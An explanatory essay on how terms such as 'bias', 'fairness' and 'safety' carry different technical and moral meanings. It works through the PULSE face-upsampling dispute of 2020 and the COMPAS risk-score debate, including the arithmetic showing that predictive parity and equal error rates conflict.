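# Words that machine learning and ethics share, and the confusions they cause

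## One word with a technical meaning and a moral one

Machine learning programs find patterns in data and use them to predict, classify or generate things. People who work in the field often use the words bias, fairness, discrimination, alignment, harm, safety and robustness, but moral philosophers, judges and newspaper readers often mean something different by them. For example, a statistician calls an estimate biased if its average result misses the true value, while most people who call a judge biased are accusing the judge of unfairness. The double meaning does little damage among colleagues. It causes more trouble when courts, employers and police forces buy the software, because judges, legislators and journalists can then repeat a researcher's sentence to readers who assume the moral meaning.

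A word is polysemous when it has several related meanings. *Polysemy* (Falkum and Vicente) gives the example of "line": one can draw a line, read a line or wait in a line. It contrasts polysemy with homonymy, where unrelated meanings happen to share a form, as when "coach" means either a bus or a sports instructor. *Polysemy and Philosophy* (Liu 2025) notes that rival ways of telling the two apart (speakers' intuitions, the history of the word, how the mind seems to store the meanings) can give different answers. *Polysemy Versus Homonymy* (Valera 2020) reports that many linguists now place words along a continuum between the two.

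The closer a word's two meanings are, the easier they are to confuse. Falkum and Vicente quote a sentence that linguists use as a test, "Arthur and his driving license expired yesterday". It sounds odd because "expired" has to mean two things at once. "The survey and the interviewer were both biased" hardly sounds odd, although the survey's bias may concern sampling and the interviewer's prejudice. The test is unreliable, since a small change of wording can reverse its result, but the example shows why a reader can carry the wrong sense of "bias" through a whole article without noticing, as both senses involve leaning steadily to one side.

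Researchers have decent reasons for borrowing such words. Newcomers can tell roughly what a quantity is for from a familiar word, and defining the word with a formula lets two laboratories check whether they got the same result. But different fields can define the same word differently. According to *Confusing Terms in Data Science*, a guide on Statistics.com, a "sample" is a collection of observations in statistics but often a single observation in machine learning.

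Other sciences have the same difficulty with the public. Writing about climate science in Physics Today (2011), Richard Somerville and Susan Joy Hassol listed terms that lay readers misunderstand. "Positive feedback" sounds like praise, "error" like a blunder, and "bias" like distortion or a political motive. They suggested replacing such words, for example using "offset from an observation" instead of "bias". That works for a temperature record, where nobody intended the political meaning, but less well for a fairness score, because the people who devised the score chose the name hoping to measure something about fairness.

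The technical sense of a word is its meaning in machine learning or statistics, which a formula or a test usually fixes. The moral sense is the one people use to praise or blame. Often there is also a legal sense, which comes from a statute or a court and may match neither. In US law, for example, "disparate impact" means a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Google's glossary of fairness terms for machine learning defines it as making decisions that affect population subgroups disproportionately, with no mention of justification. An employer who can prove that a warehouse job requires a lifting test might therefore win in court and still have a disparate impact by the glossary's definition.

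An operational definition is a measurement that stands in for a concept. Google's "fairness metric" is designed to be one, since it is a mathematical definition of fairness that can be measured. The glossary illustrates several such metrics with a university that receives 100 applications from each of two nations from *Gulliver's Travels*. Of the Lilliputians, 90 are qualified, and the university admits 45 of them along with 3 of the 10 unqualified applicants. Of the Brobdingnagians, only 10 are qualified, and it admits 5 of them along with 9 of the 90 unqualified applicants. These admissions satisfy equality of opportunity, because qualified applicants from either nation have a 50% chance of getting in. They fail demographic parity, which compares overall admission rates, because the university admits 48% of Lilliputians and 14% of Brobdingnagians. They also fail equalized odds, which additionally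 requires that unqualified applicants from both nations have the same chance of rejection, because the university rejects 70% of unqualified Lilliputians and 90% of unqualified Brobdingnagians. Brobdingnagian secondary schools teach no mathematics in Google's example, which parents there would probably complain about first, but none of the three metrics measures this.

The table gives the technical and moral meanings of ten words. "Value", "agent" and "policy" come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward. Their technical definitions follow Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* and 2020 lecture slides from Rose-Hulman, an engineering college in Indiana.

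| Word | Technical sense | Moral or everyday sense |
|---|---|---|
| bias | Systematic error in an estimate or a sample | Prejudice or favouritism |
| fairness | Equality between groups on a chosen statistic | Treating people justly |
| discrimination | Telling classes of input apart; also a gap between groups in a model's outputs | Wrongly treating people worse because of their group |
| alignment | Match between a model's behaviour and a target its developers chose | Having good values and acting on them |
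| harm | An output in a category that a test counts as harmful | Damage to somebody's life or interests |
| safety | A low rate of failure on specified tests | Freedom from serious danger |
| robustness | Steady performance when inputs change | Sturdiness, dependability |
| value | Total reward an agent can expect from a given state onward | What matters, or a principle someone lives by |
| agent | Whatever picks actions by a policy so as to maximise expected reward; also software that carries out tasks for a user | Someone who acts and can answer for it |
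| policy | A rule that maps each state to an action | A course that a government or organisation adopts |

A program that learns noughts and crosses can be an agent with a policy and a value function, and nobody mistakes it for a person with principles. These three terms are easier to misread when the program is a chatbot that discusses ethics.

### Verbal disputes and how to test for them

Two people who argue over a word with more than one meaning may not disagree about anything else. The standard example comes from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means being to the north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. James thought anyone who drew this distinction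 would have nothing left to argue over.

David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word means. His test is to bar the word and have the parties look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that was part of their original argument. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about something real. Otherwise, it was probably verbal. A variant replaces the word with numbered versions. Suppose two officials at the university in Google's example disagree about whether its admissions are fair. "Fair-1" could mean that qualified applicants have equal chances, and "fair-2" that both nations have equal admission rates. Both officials can agree that the admissions are fair-1 but not fair-2. If that ends the argument, it was about the word. If one still insists that the university ought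 to take more Brobdingnagians to make up for their weaker schools, and the other denies it, their disagreement is real.

The test also reveals false agreement. Chalmers points out that people can agree with the same sentence only because they understand it differently, and "AI should be fair" is a likely example.

Barring a disputed word has limits, and Chalmers sets out the main ones himself. Sometimes the word matters in its own right. Whether an act counts as "torture" may be a verbal question at one level, but a community that applies the word will treat the act differently, and a court applying a statute cannot simply bar the statute's terms. In such cases, what the word ought to mean is a substantive question, and the answer may depend on people's purposes and values.

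The harder limit concerns moral words. Suppose a Kantian, who judges acts by duties, disagrees with a consequentialist, who judges them by results. If they can't use "right", they will restate their disagreement with "ought". If they can't use any moral terms, they may have no way left to state it. Chalmers thinks they have then reached a bedrock concept, one so basic that no plainer words exist for it, and he doesn't conclude that they agreed all along. Disputes about fairness may reach this point quickly, because without "fair", "just", "deserve" and "ought", two people can still disagree but be unable to say how.

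So the test is a rule of thumb, which is all Chalmers claims for it. Philosophers have not settled on a definition of a merely verbal dispute either; Jenkins (2013), in *Merely Verbal Disputes*, finds problems with the existing accounts and offers another. Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that to call a dispute merely verbal, if one is correct, is to declare it over. The diagnosis deserves some care because this makes it a convenient reply to a critic.

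Some disputes over a word continue even when everyone has distinguished its senses and no one is confused. The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagined a bowling championship with no points and no judges. Each team has its own style, one fast, another straight, another with spin, and each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they believe it plays the game best. Gallie argued that words such as "art" and "democracy" work like this. People use them to praise an achievement with several parts, but they rank the parts differently and know that others do too, and new circumstances keep changing what would count as success. To distinguish such concepts from confusions, he added two conditions. All sides must look back to a shared exemplar, and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or improve what they admire in it. He thought social justice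 had two competing descriptions, one in which people get what they merit and another in which everyone who co-operates is assured of a decent life. The two university officials are having nearly the same dispute. It is debatable whether "fairness" has a shared exemplar, but it is a far better candidate for an essentially contested concept than "statistical bias", which is not a term of praise.

### Four ways a shared word misleads

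The examples here are invented, and a real case can combine several of them.

A listener may mistake a technical claim for a moral one. For example, a statistician might tell a council that its forecast of school places is unbiased, meaning that the errors average out to zero, and the council might then announce that the forecast is fair to every neighbourhood. The statistician could prevent this mistake by adding that the errors can average out to zero even if the forecast is too high for one neighbourhood and too low for another every year.

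People can also substitute a measurement for the moral or legal concept behind it. A bank might check that it approves loans for the same share of men and women, then state in its annual report that it does not discriminate. It might still charge women more interest, which would not change the approval rates. Explaining the word "discrimination" won't help much here, since the bank's staff may already know what it means but have stopped looking beyond the approval rates.

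A speaker can also use a word in its wide sense to make a claim, then defend the claim only in the narrow sense. For example, a company might advertise a "safe" chatbot for teenagers, then tell a parent who complains about its dieting advice that "safe" refers to its score on a test about weapons. Some speakers may do this on purpose, but it can also happen when the advertising and testing departments each use the word honestly.

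People can mistake a disagreement about values for one about facts or words. Suppose two admissions officers argue over whether a scoring formula is fair, and each keeps sending the other more data. They already accept the same figures, but one wants to reward preparation and the other wants to make up for bad schools.

Chalmers's test sorts these cases fairly well. Without the word "unbiased", the council can announce only that the errors cancel. Without "discriminate", the bank can report only that it approves equal shares, which is true but much less impressive. The company would have to describe the weapons test in its advertisement. The two officers would still disagree, but perhaps about the right question.

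### Warnings from inside the field

Machine learning researchers have complained about their own vocabulary for some time. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, a workshop paper, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) listed misuse of language as one of four bad habits in the field. They objected to "suggestive definitions", new technical terms whose everyday meaning implies claims that nobody has argued for, such as "curiosity" and "fear" as names for techniques. They also objected to overloading, in which authors stretch a term that already has a precise meaning. They used AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's phrase "suitcase words" for words that combine many meanings, and wrote that "bias" had become one in the fairness literature, where legal, philosophical and statistical language mix.

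Lipton and Steinhardt objected that fairness researchers had taken terms from complicated legal doctrine, such as disparate impact, and applied them to simple equations. "Fairness", "opportunity" and "discrimination" came to denote simple statistics of a model's predictions. Lipton and Steinhardt thought that researchers were losing sight of the difference and that policymakers were getting a false idea of how easily engineers can build ethics into software. They supported their broader complaint about language with examples, including a slip of Lipton's own, but only speculated that the habits were spreading, so their paper is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. They did not want to ban suitcase words, which hold several meanings at once, because such a word can work as the name of a university department even though it causes confusion in a technical argument.

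Scholars whose terms are borrowed can also feel wronged. Cushing, Little and Osti (2026), in *Reciprocal Collaboration*, cite a 2024 study of joint projects with scientists and engineers, in which researchers from the arts, humanities and social sciences believed that others had "co-opted" their terms without involving them. It would be awkward to stop using such terms now because, as Lipton and Steinhardt observed, once a suggestive term has a technical meaning, later authors confuse their readers whether they keep it or replace it.

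## Bias: the 2020 dispute over a face-reconstruction model

English took "bias" from French in the sixteenth century as a word for a slanting line, and tailors still cut cloth on the bias. Players of bowls used it for the lopsided weight or shape that makes a ball curve, and people soon used it for a person's inclination toward one side. Statisticians later adopted it for errors that tend in one direction instead of cancelling out.

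Computer scientists then gave the word two meanings that are hard to reconcile. In 1980 Tom Mitchell argued that a learning program needs biases, meaning any basis other than the data for preferring one generalisation to another. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum used the word only for systems that systematically and unfairly discriminate against some people in favour of others. A credit program that turns down people who never pay their bills is not biased in their sense, but one that marks down applicants with ethnic surnames is. Under these definitions, every learning program must be biased in Mitchell's sense, but none should be biased in Friedman and Nissenbaum's.

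### Five technical senses

An estimator is a rule for estimating a quantity from a sample. Its bias is the average of its estimates over all the samples one might have drawn, minus the true value. For example, take a population with equal numbers of 0s and 2s. Its mean is 1 and every value lies exactly 1 away from that, so its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is also 1. Someone who knows neither the mean nor the variance draws two values with replacement to estimate the variance. There are four equally likely samples.

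| Sample | Squared distances from the sample's own mean, added up | Divided by n = 2 | Divided by n − 1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Dividing by n gives 0.5 on average, a bias of −0.5, while dividing by n − 1 gives 1 on average and has no bias. The first estimate is too low on average because a sample's values lie closer to their own mean than to the population's. For example, the sample 0, 0 has no spread around its own mean, although both values are 1 away from the population mean.

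An unbiased estimator isn't necessarily better. In this example it always gives 0 or 2, so it is never right, whereas the biased one is exactly right half the time. The biased one also has the smaller average squared error, 0.5 against 1. Statisticians split that error into the squared bias plus the estimator's own variance, which is how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. The sum is 0.25 + 0.25 for the biased estimator and 0 + 1 for the unbiased one.

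This is a small case of the bias-variance trade-off. A predictive model that is too simple tends to err in the same direction whatever data it is trained on, while a very flexible one fits the quirks of its training set. Accepting a little bias is often worthwhile if it removes a lot of variance.

Mitchell's sense of bias is now called inductive bias. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, explain why every learner needs it. Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of data perfectly, and most of them just memorise it. If the data are 2, 4 and 6, a straight line gives 8 as the next value, but curves through the same three points can give any number. A program therefore has to favour some functions over others before it can predict anything. If the bias is too weak, the program overfits, learning the noise along with the pattern. If the bias is too strong, the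 program underfits and does badly even on the data it has seen.

The bias term in a neural network is a number, b. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results together, adds b and applies a fixed function f, so its output for two inputs is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). If f turns negative numbers into zero and b is −3, the output stays at zero until the weighted inputs add up to more than 3. Setting b to zero would not make the neuron fairer, and Google warns readers of its glossary not to confuse this sense of "bias" with the word's other senses.

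A sample is biased when its collection method makes it differ systematically from the population. Google's example is a film survey given only to people in the front row. Varoquaux, a machine learning researcher, describes a more serious case, a medical model built early in an epidemic from completed hospital stays. Only patients with mild illness had gone home by then, so the data left out the sickest. Varoquaux suggests defining bias as a gap between the data one has and the behaviour one wants. On that definition, people who want different behaviour can disagree about whether the same data are biased.

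### A blurred photograph of Barack Obama

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020), a paper by researchers at Duke University, presented a program of the same name that turns a tiny, blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. The program searches the possible outputs of StyleGAN, a face generator that Nvidia researchers had trained on photographs from Flickr, for a realistic face that matches the blurred picture when shrunk. Many different sharp faces shrink to the same blurred picture, so the program can't recover the original, and the result is an invented person who might have been in the picture.

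On June 19 a Twitter user called Bomze posted a version of the model that anyone could run. The next day another user gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama and got back an image of a white man. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) reported that the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also came out looking white. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020), Brad Wyble, a professor at Penn State, wrote that the Obama image "speaks volumes about the dangers of bias in AI."

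Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, answered on June 21 in posts that Andrey Kurenkov collected for The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. "ML systems are biased when data is biased," he wrote. He explained that the network had learned from mostly white faces, and predicted that the exact same system, trained on pictures from Senegal, would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, technical co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, replied the same day in a post that the AI Incident Database preserves. She wrote that she was sick of this framing and added, "You can’t just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias."

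LeCun also claimed that day that engineers should be more careful about bias than researchers, because bias does more damage in a product than in an academic paper. On June 22 he posted a thread of 17 tweets in reply to Gebru. He pointed out that he had not written that systems are biased *only* when data is biased, and said his claim was about this one model. He then listed five causes of what he called societal bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective it optimises and the way people deploy it. He ended by asking for a non-emotional discussion. Gebru replied that she had better things to do. VentureBeat, whose account is highly critical of LeCun, reported that many female AI researchers found the request sexist. Others defended him as patient and polite.

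On June 25 LeCun wrote that he admired Gebru's work and was sorry that the way he had communicated had become the story. Gebru answered that this had happened because his way of communicating was part of a pattern of marginalisation. LeCun left Twitter that Sunday, asking people to stop attacking Gebru and his other critics.

### Which parts were about the word

Chalmers's test, which bars the disputed word, resolves a fair amount of this dispute. Restated without "biased", LeCun's claim in his first post is that PULSE produced white faces because StyleGAN had learned from mostly white ones, and Gebru's is that the harm machine learning does has other causes too. Both could be true, and LeCun conceded most of Gebru's point in his list of five causes. He was also right that "when" does not mean "only when". But he had offered the sentence to a large audience as the explanation of a notorious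 failure, and many people in the field did think that fixing the data would fix bias. Kurenkov considers both readings reasonable and thinks LeCun could have just said that he hadn't meant "only when".

A second misunderstanding was only about what "bias" meant. Charles Isbell, a computer scientist, wrote that he was confused, since surely everyone knew that learning algorithms have inductive biases in addition to whatever bias is in the data. LeCun replied that he had been talking only about the "garden variety" kind of bias, not inductive bias.

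The phrase "unbiased data" also caused confusion. As The Verge pointed out, a set of faces that accurately reflected the population of the United Kingdom would be unbiased in the statistician's sense, but it would be mostly white, and a model trained on it would probably work better on white faces. LeCun's preferred remedy was to show the network equal numbers from each category during training. That removes one kind of bias by deliberately making the sample unrepresentative, which is bias in the statistician's sense. Alex Rubinsteyn, another participant, observed that equalising the categories was itself an algorithmic choice.

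A factual disagreement remained after these clarifications. LeCun maintained that data is the primary source of bias in modern networks because they learn from raw inputs instead of hand-designed features. Several researchers thought this was wrong, or at least that he had not shown it.

### How much of it was the data

Menon and colleagues investigated the question in a revised version of their paper. They tried changing the region of StyleGAN's outputs that PULSE searches and restarting the search from many random points, but neither seemed to make a difference. They also measured how often PULSE found any matching face. It found one for 79% of pictures of Black people, 83% of pictures of white people and between 87% and 90% for five other groups, and these differences do not appear to explain the bias. They concluded that StyleGAN was probably the cause, and cited an earlier study in which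 73% of the faces StyleGAN generated were white and 10% were Black.

The artist Mario Klingemann told The Verge that he had used the same StyleGAN model with another search method, starting from different random points, and had obtained more non-white faces from the same blurred photo of Obama. He posted only a few images, and Menon and colleagues gave no figures for their own restarts, so neither result is strong evidence.

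Later experiments are more informative. In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) used cats and dogs to avoid the difficulty of classifying people by race. They trained a generator on 20% cats and 80% dogs, then gave PULSE blurred pictures of 125 cats and 500 dogs. At a resolution of 8 by 8 pixels, it turned 101 of the cats into dogs and 10 of the dogs into cats. When they reversed the proportions, it turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats and only one of 500 cats into a dog. So far this supports LeCun, since PULSE tended to turn the animal that was rarer in the training data into the more common one.

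But the majority group appeared in the model's output much more often than in its data. Jalal and colleagues show how aiming for accuracy can cause this. Suppose that 80% of the animals in a population are dogs and the rest are cats, and that a cat photo is twice as likely as a dog photo to produce a particular blur. The chance that the blurred animal is a dog is still 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds, so a program that always picks the likelier animal will produce a dog. If no blur favors cats more strongly than this one, the program will never produce a cat, even if its data match the population exactly.

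Jalal and colleagues propose instead choosing a picture at random, in proportion to how probable each one is given the blur. This method got 70 cats and 59 dogs wrong with the same generator and the same 8-by-8 blurs, so the improvement came from the design alone. It roughly equalised the number of mistakes but not the rate, since 56% of the cats still came out as dogs and only 12% of the dogs came out as cats. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness.

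Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, came close to running LeCun's Senegal experiment. They trained five methods twice, once on about 87,000 faces spread roughly evenly over seven racial categories and once on a subset of about 20,000 that was over 80% white. They then checked whether a classifier assigned the reconstructed face to the same category as the original. For the method DDRM, the share of mismatches fell from 68% with the mostly white data to 36% with the balanced data, but for PULSE it fell only from 65% to 59%. They also tested blurred images averaged until they held no information about race. From these, PULSE trained on the balanced data produced no faces that the classifier labelled white, and nearly all were labelled Southeast Asian or Latino.

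These comparisons are imperfect because the balanced set was also about four times as large, and the classifier was right only about 71% of the time on the whole dataset, although the researchers tested only pictures it had labelled correctly. Still, the results suggest that balanced data would not have fixed PULSE. LeCun was probably right about the main reason its faces came out white in particular, but the method also mattered, as his critics said, and it seems to have mattered more for PULSE than for most of its rivals.

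People also disagreed about who should have checked the program. Deborah Raji, a researcher in AI accountability, told The Verge that it was astounding that nobody had tested it on people of color, and that research sets the norms for the products that follow. LeCun replied that he had never denied that research sets norms. Some commenters thought it was enough for researchers to state the limits of their data, since they need standard datasets to compare their work with earlier results. Menon and colleagues added such a statement and a model card, which is a short report on how a model performs for different groups. Gebru had helped devise the model card format.

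Gebru's objection went beyond testing, so someone could accept every number above and still disagree with her. In a tutorial shortly before the dispute, she had said that fairness concerns society as well as datasets and mathematics, and had asked her colleagues to notice how people use computer vision to marginalise others. Vidushi Marda, another researcher, wrote that the Obama picture called for rethinking which people and institutions build such technology.

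### Two attempts to sort the senses

Hellström and colleagues published a taxonomy of bias in the same year, organized by the steps of building a model. Historical bias already exists in the world. Bias in the data can come from the choice of what to record, faulty measurement, sampling, the people who label the examples, or another model whose output serves as input. Bias in learning includes inductive bias and the effect of settings the programmer picks by hand. They reserve the term "model bias" for the bias one observes in the finished model. This bias has several definitions, some of them incompatible.

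This vocabulary would have helped in June 2020. LeCun could have written that PULSE inherited its model bias from the sampling bias in StyleGAN's training pictures. A critic could have answered that the search method contributed as well, and no one would have needed to guess what "biased" meant. Hellström and colleagues also point out that one kind of bias can reduce another. For example, a programmer can restrict a model to functions whose error rates are the same for two groups. This strengthens the inductive bias, because the model has fewer functions to choose from, and reduces the model bias. The taxonomy helps identify where an observed difference came from, but it is less useful for deciding whether the difference is wrong.

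Emory and Grossman (2026) start from that question in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice*, written for lawyers and judges. They distinguish three kinds of bias. The first is a useful tendency towards the intended output, as when autocorrect prefers "the" to "teh". The second is statistical bias, which covers inaccuracies in the model or its data. The third is discriminatory bias, which is harmful or unfair treatment of protected groups. They discuss the bias term separately.

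Emory and Grossman illustrate the difference with a die weighted to land on six. A gambler who secretly uses it cheats the other players. Students who make an identical die cheat nobody if their teacher has promised the whole class a better grade for rolling sixes by any method. The two dice roll sixes equally often, so the wrong must lie in how the gambler uses the die. They say that purpose, transparency and legitimate goals are what matter.

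Surprisingly, then, they also write that "all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias". If statistical bias means inaccuracy, this is false. Suppose that a bank's loan officers have always turned down applicants of one religion, and the bank trains a model to predict their decisions. The model could predict every decision correctly. If the bank then lets it decide, those applicants get the same unjust refusals, even though the model is accurate. Hellström and colleagues point out more generally that most measures of model bias take the recorded outcomes as correct, so a model can pass them and still be as biased as the people it learned from. Emory and Grossman's own notes include a quotation to the same effect, that historical bias can arise "even if data is perfectly measured and sampled."

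They could reply that the bank predicted the wrong thing. The model's refusals are systematic errors when measured against who would have repaid, so there was a statistical bias after all. This reply works for the bank, but choosing what to measure against then becomes the moral judgment. It also fails where the prediction is both accurate and relevant. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer had required women to pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average, which both sides accepted. The US Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful discrimination anyway, because the law protects individuals and many women do not outlive the average man. Such a prediction can be unbiased in the statistician's sense, like the council's forecast of school places.

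Other writers distinguish error from injustice. Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Discrimination in AI*, define bias as deviation from a standard. They argue that a program that favours young applicants discriminates only if the job doesn't justify the preference, which can't be determined from the ratio of young to old people hired. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, define bias as any departure from a standard of symmetry and then ask what, if anything, is wrong with it. A bias may misrepresent the facts, be unfair to people, violate an ideal about how to reach decisions, or do more than one of these. Their example is a model trained on American loan repayments from 1931 to 2023, a period that included open discrimination against non-white and female borrowers. They would accept the bias in those records for describing the past, but they think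 it may be unfair when deciding who gets a loan now, and suggest correcting the data or constraining the model.

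## Bias and fairness: the COMPAS risk score

COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe, the company that sells it, calculates the scores from 137 questions about things like the defendant's criminal record, friends' drug use and fights at school. Race is not one of the questions. A score of 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County, Florida, uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

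In May 2016 ProPublica's *Machine Bias* called COMPAS "biased against blacks" in its subtitle. The article begins with two people arrested in Broward County. An 18-year-old Black woman who, with a friend, had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter scored 8. A 41-year-old white man who had shoplifted tools, and had earlier served five years for armed robbery, scored 3. Two years later she had no new charges and he was in prison for breaking into a warehouse. Two cases prove little about a program that has scored thousands of people, so the accusation depends on what the reporters found when they counted everyone.

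### What ProPublica counted

According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county scored in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 scored before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. For the main comparison, they used the 7,214 people with at least two years of later records. They checked who was arrested again within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date, and treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of such an arrest.

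| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, score 1–4 | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, score 5–10 | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, score 1–4 | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, score 5–10 | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of people scoring 5–10 who had a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom the score flagged. For Black defendants, it was 805 out of 1,795. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the score did not flag. COMPAS was wrong about equally often for both races, but it tended to overestimate the risk of Black defendants and underestimate that of white defendants. ProPublica called this pattern bias. Its use of the word resembles the statistician's, in which errors tend to be in one direction, but adds a comparison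 between groups and an accusation of unfairness.

The accusation mattered because judges acted on the scores. Wisconsin courts saw them at sentencing. One man there, who had stolen a lawnmower, agreed to a plea deal that recommended a year in county jail. After reading that he was at high risk of future violence, the judge overturned the deal and sentenced him to two years in prison. The judge later cut this to 18 months and said the original sentence would probably have been that long without COMPAS.

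### What the critics meant by bias

Northpointe disputed the analysis from the start. *Response to ProPublica*, which the company published under its later name, Equivant, maintains that the "correct classification statistics" show no racial bias and that the scores are equally accurate for Black and white people. The company preferred the statistic in the last row of the table, the rate of new arrests among people with a high score. If that rate is about equal across races, the score has predictive parity. ProPublica had already published those figures and noted that the rate was slightly higher for Black defendants.

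The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp made a fuller case in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They took their definition of bias from the professional standards for educational and psychological tests. Under those standards, a test is biased if the same score predicts different results for different groups, and a group's higher average score is not evidence of bias. Using ProPublica's data on 5,278 defendants, they found that 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants with low scores had a new arrest. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium scores, and 73% and 75% for high ones. In a randomly chosen pair of defendants of the same race, one with a new arrest and one without, the one with the arrest had the higher score about 69% of the time for white defendants and 70% for Black defendants. Adding race to a defendant's score, age and sex did not significantly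 improve predictions of a new arrest.

Some of their objections were not about the word "bias". One was that Northpointe had developed the scales for people on probation or parole, while ProPublica had studied people awaiting trial. This is a reasonable complaint, but Broward County did use the scores before trial, so it counts against the county at least as much as against the reporters. They also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. When they counted only scores of 8 or more as high, the false positive rates fell sharply, to 5% for white defendants and 14% for Black defendants, but the rate for Black defendants went from about twice the rate for white defendants to nearly three times. ProPublica had reported a similar result, so the choice of cutoff does not explain the gap.

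### Why no score could satisfy both sides

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected. The reason takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

Take a group of N people, of whom a share p will have a new arrest. This p is the group's base rate. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of those people whom the score misses, so the score correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who will have a new arrest. Each correct flag therefore comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a PPV of 70%, for example, there are three wrong flags for every seven correct ones. Multiplying the correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags. The false positive rate, FPR, is that number divided by the N × (1 − p) people who will have no new arrest. N cancels out, which leaves:

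FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the second and third factors are the same for both, so the false positive rates must differ whenever the base rates do. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30%, but the base rates are 50% and 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will have a new arrest | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 350 | 140 |
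| Of these, missed | 150 | 60 |
| Will have no new arrest | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

The formula gives the same results: 1 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.3 for group A and 0.25 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.075 for group B. In both groups, a person who is flagged has a 70% chance of a new arrest, which would satisfy Northpointe. ProPublica would still object, because among people who will have no new arrest, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

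Each way to close the gap has a drawback. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 7.5% with the same PPV, the score would have to miss about 412 of the 500 people in group A who will have a new arrest, instead of 150. Chouldechova calculates that in the Broward data, matching the white false positive rate in this way would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70%. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the PPVs differ, which a court could do by using a different cutoff for each race. A high-risk label would then indicate a different chance of a new arrest depending on the defendant's race.

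The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, and neither was true in Broward County, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. With equal PPVs and equal false negative rates, these base rates would have made the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white rate. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were rearrested than of the white defendants who were.

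Strictly, Flores and colleagues tested calibration, which differs slightly from predictive parity. Calibration requires each score from 1 to 10 to mean the same risk for both groups, whereas predictive parity concerns everyone above a cutoff. A calibrated score can fail predictive parity if one group's high scores are mostly 5s and the other's are mostly 10s. Chouldechova cites work by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan showing that calibration, too, conflicts with similar requirements about errors.

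All these figures are based on arrests, and many crimes never lead to one. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose 500 people in each group of the example reoffend, but police catch all 500 in group A and only 200 in group B. The different base rates would then come entirely from policing, and 300 of the 800 people in group B who were not rearrested would have reoffended. A score could predict arrests equally well for both groups and still greatly understate the risk of crime in group B. Flores and colleagues also list their reliance on new arrests as a limitation.

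### Test researchers had the same argument

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the dispute to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which outlawed discrimination by most employers and by institutions with federal funding. People soon asked whether aptitude tests broke the law. In 1966, T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service formally defined test bias. She fitted a single line predicting students' college grades from their scores on the SAT, an admissions test. By her definition, the test was biased for a group if the line's predictions for its members were consistently too high or too low. She added that "biased" might then suggest "unfair", especially if the predictions were too low. Her own study of three colleges found little evidence of such bias, but later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they got.

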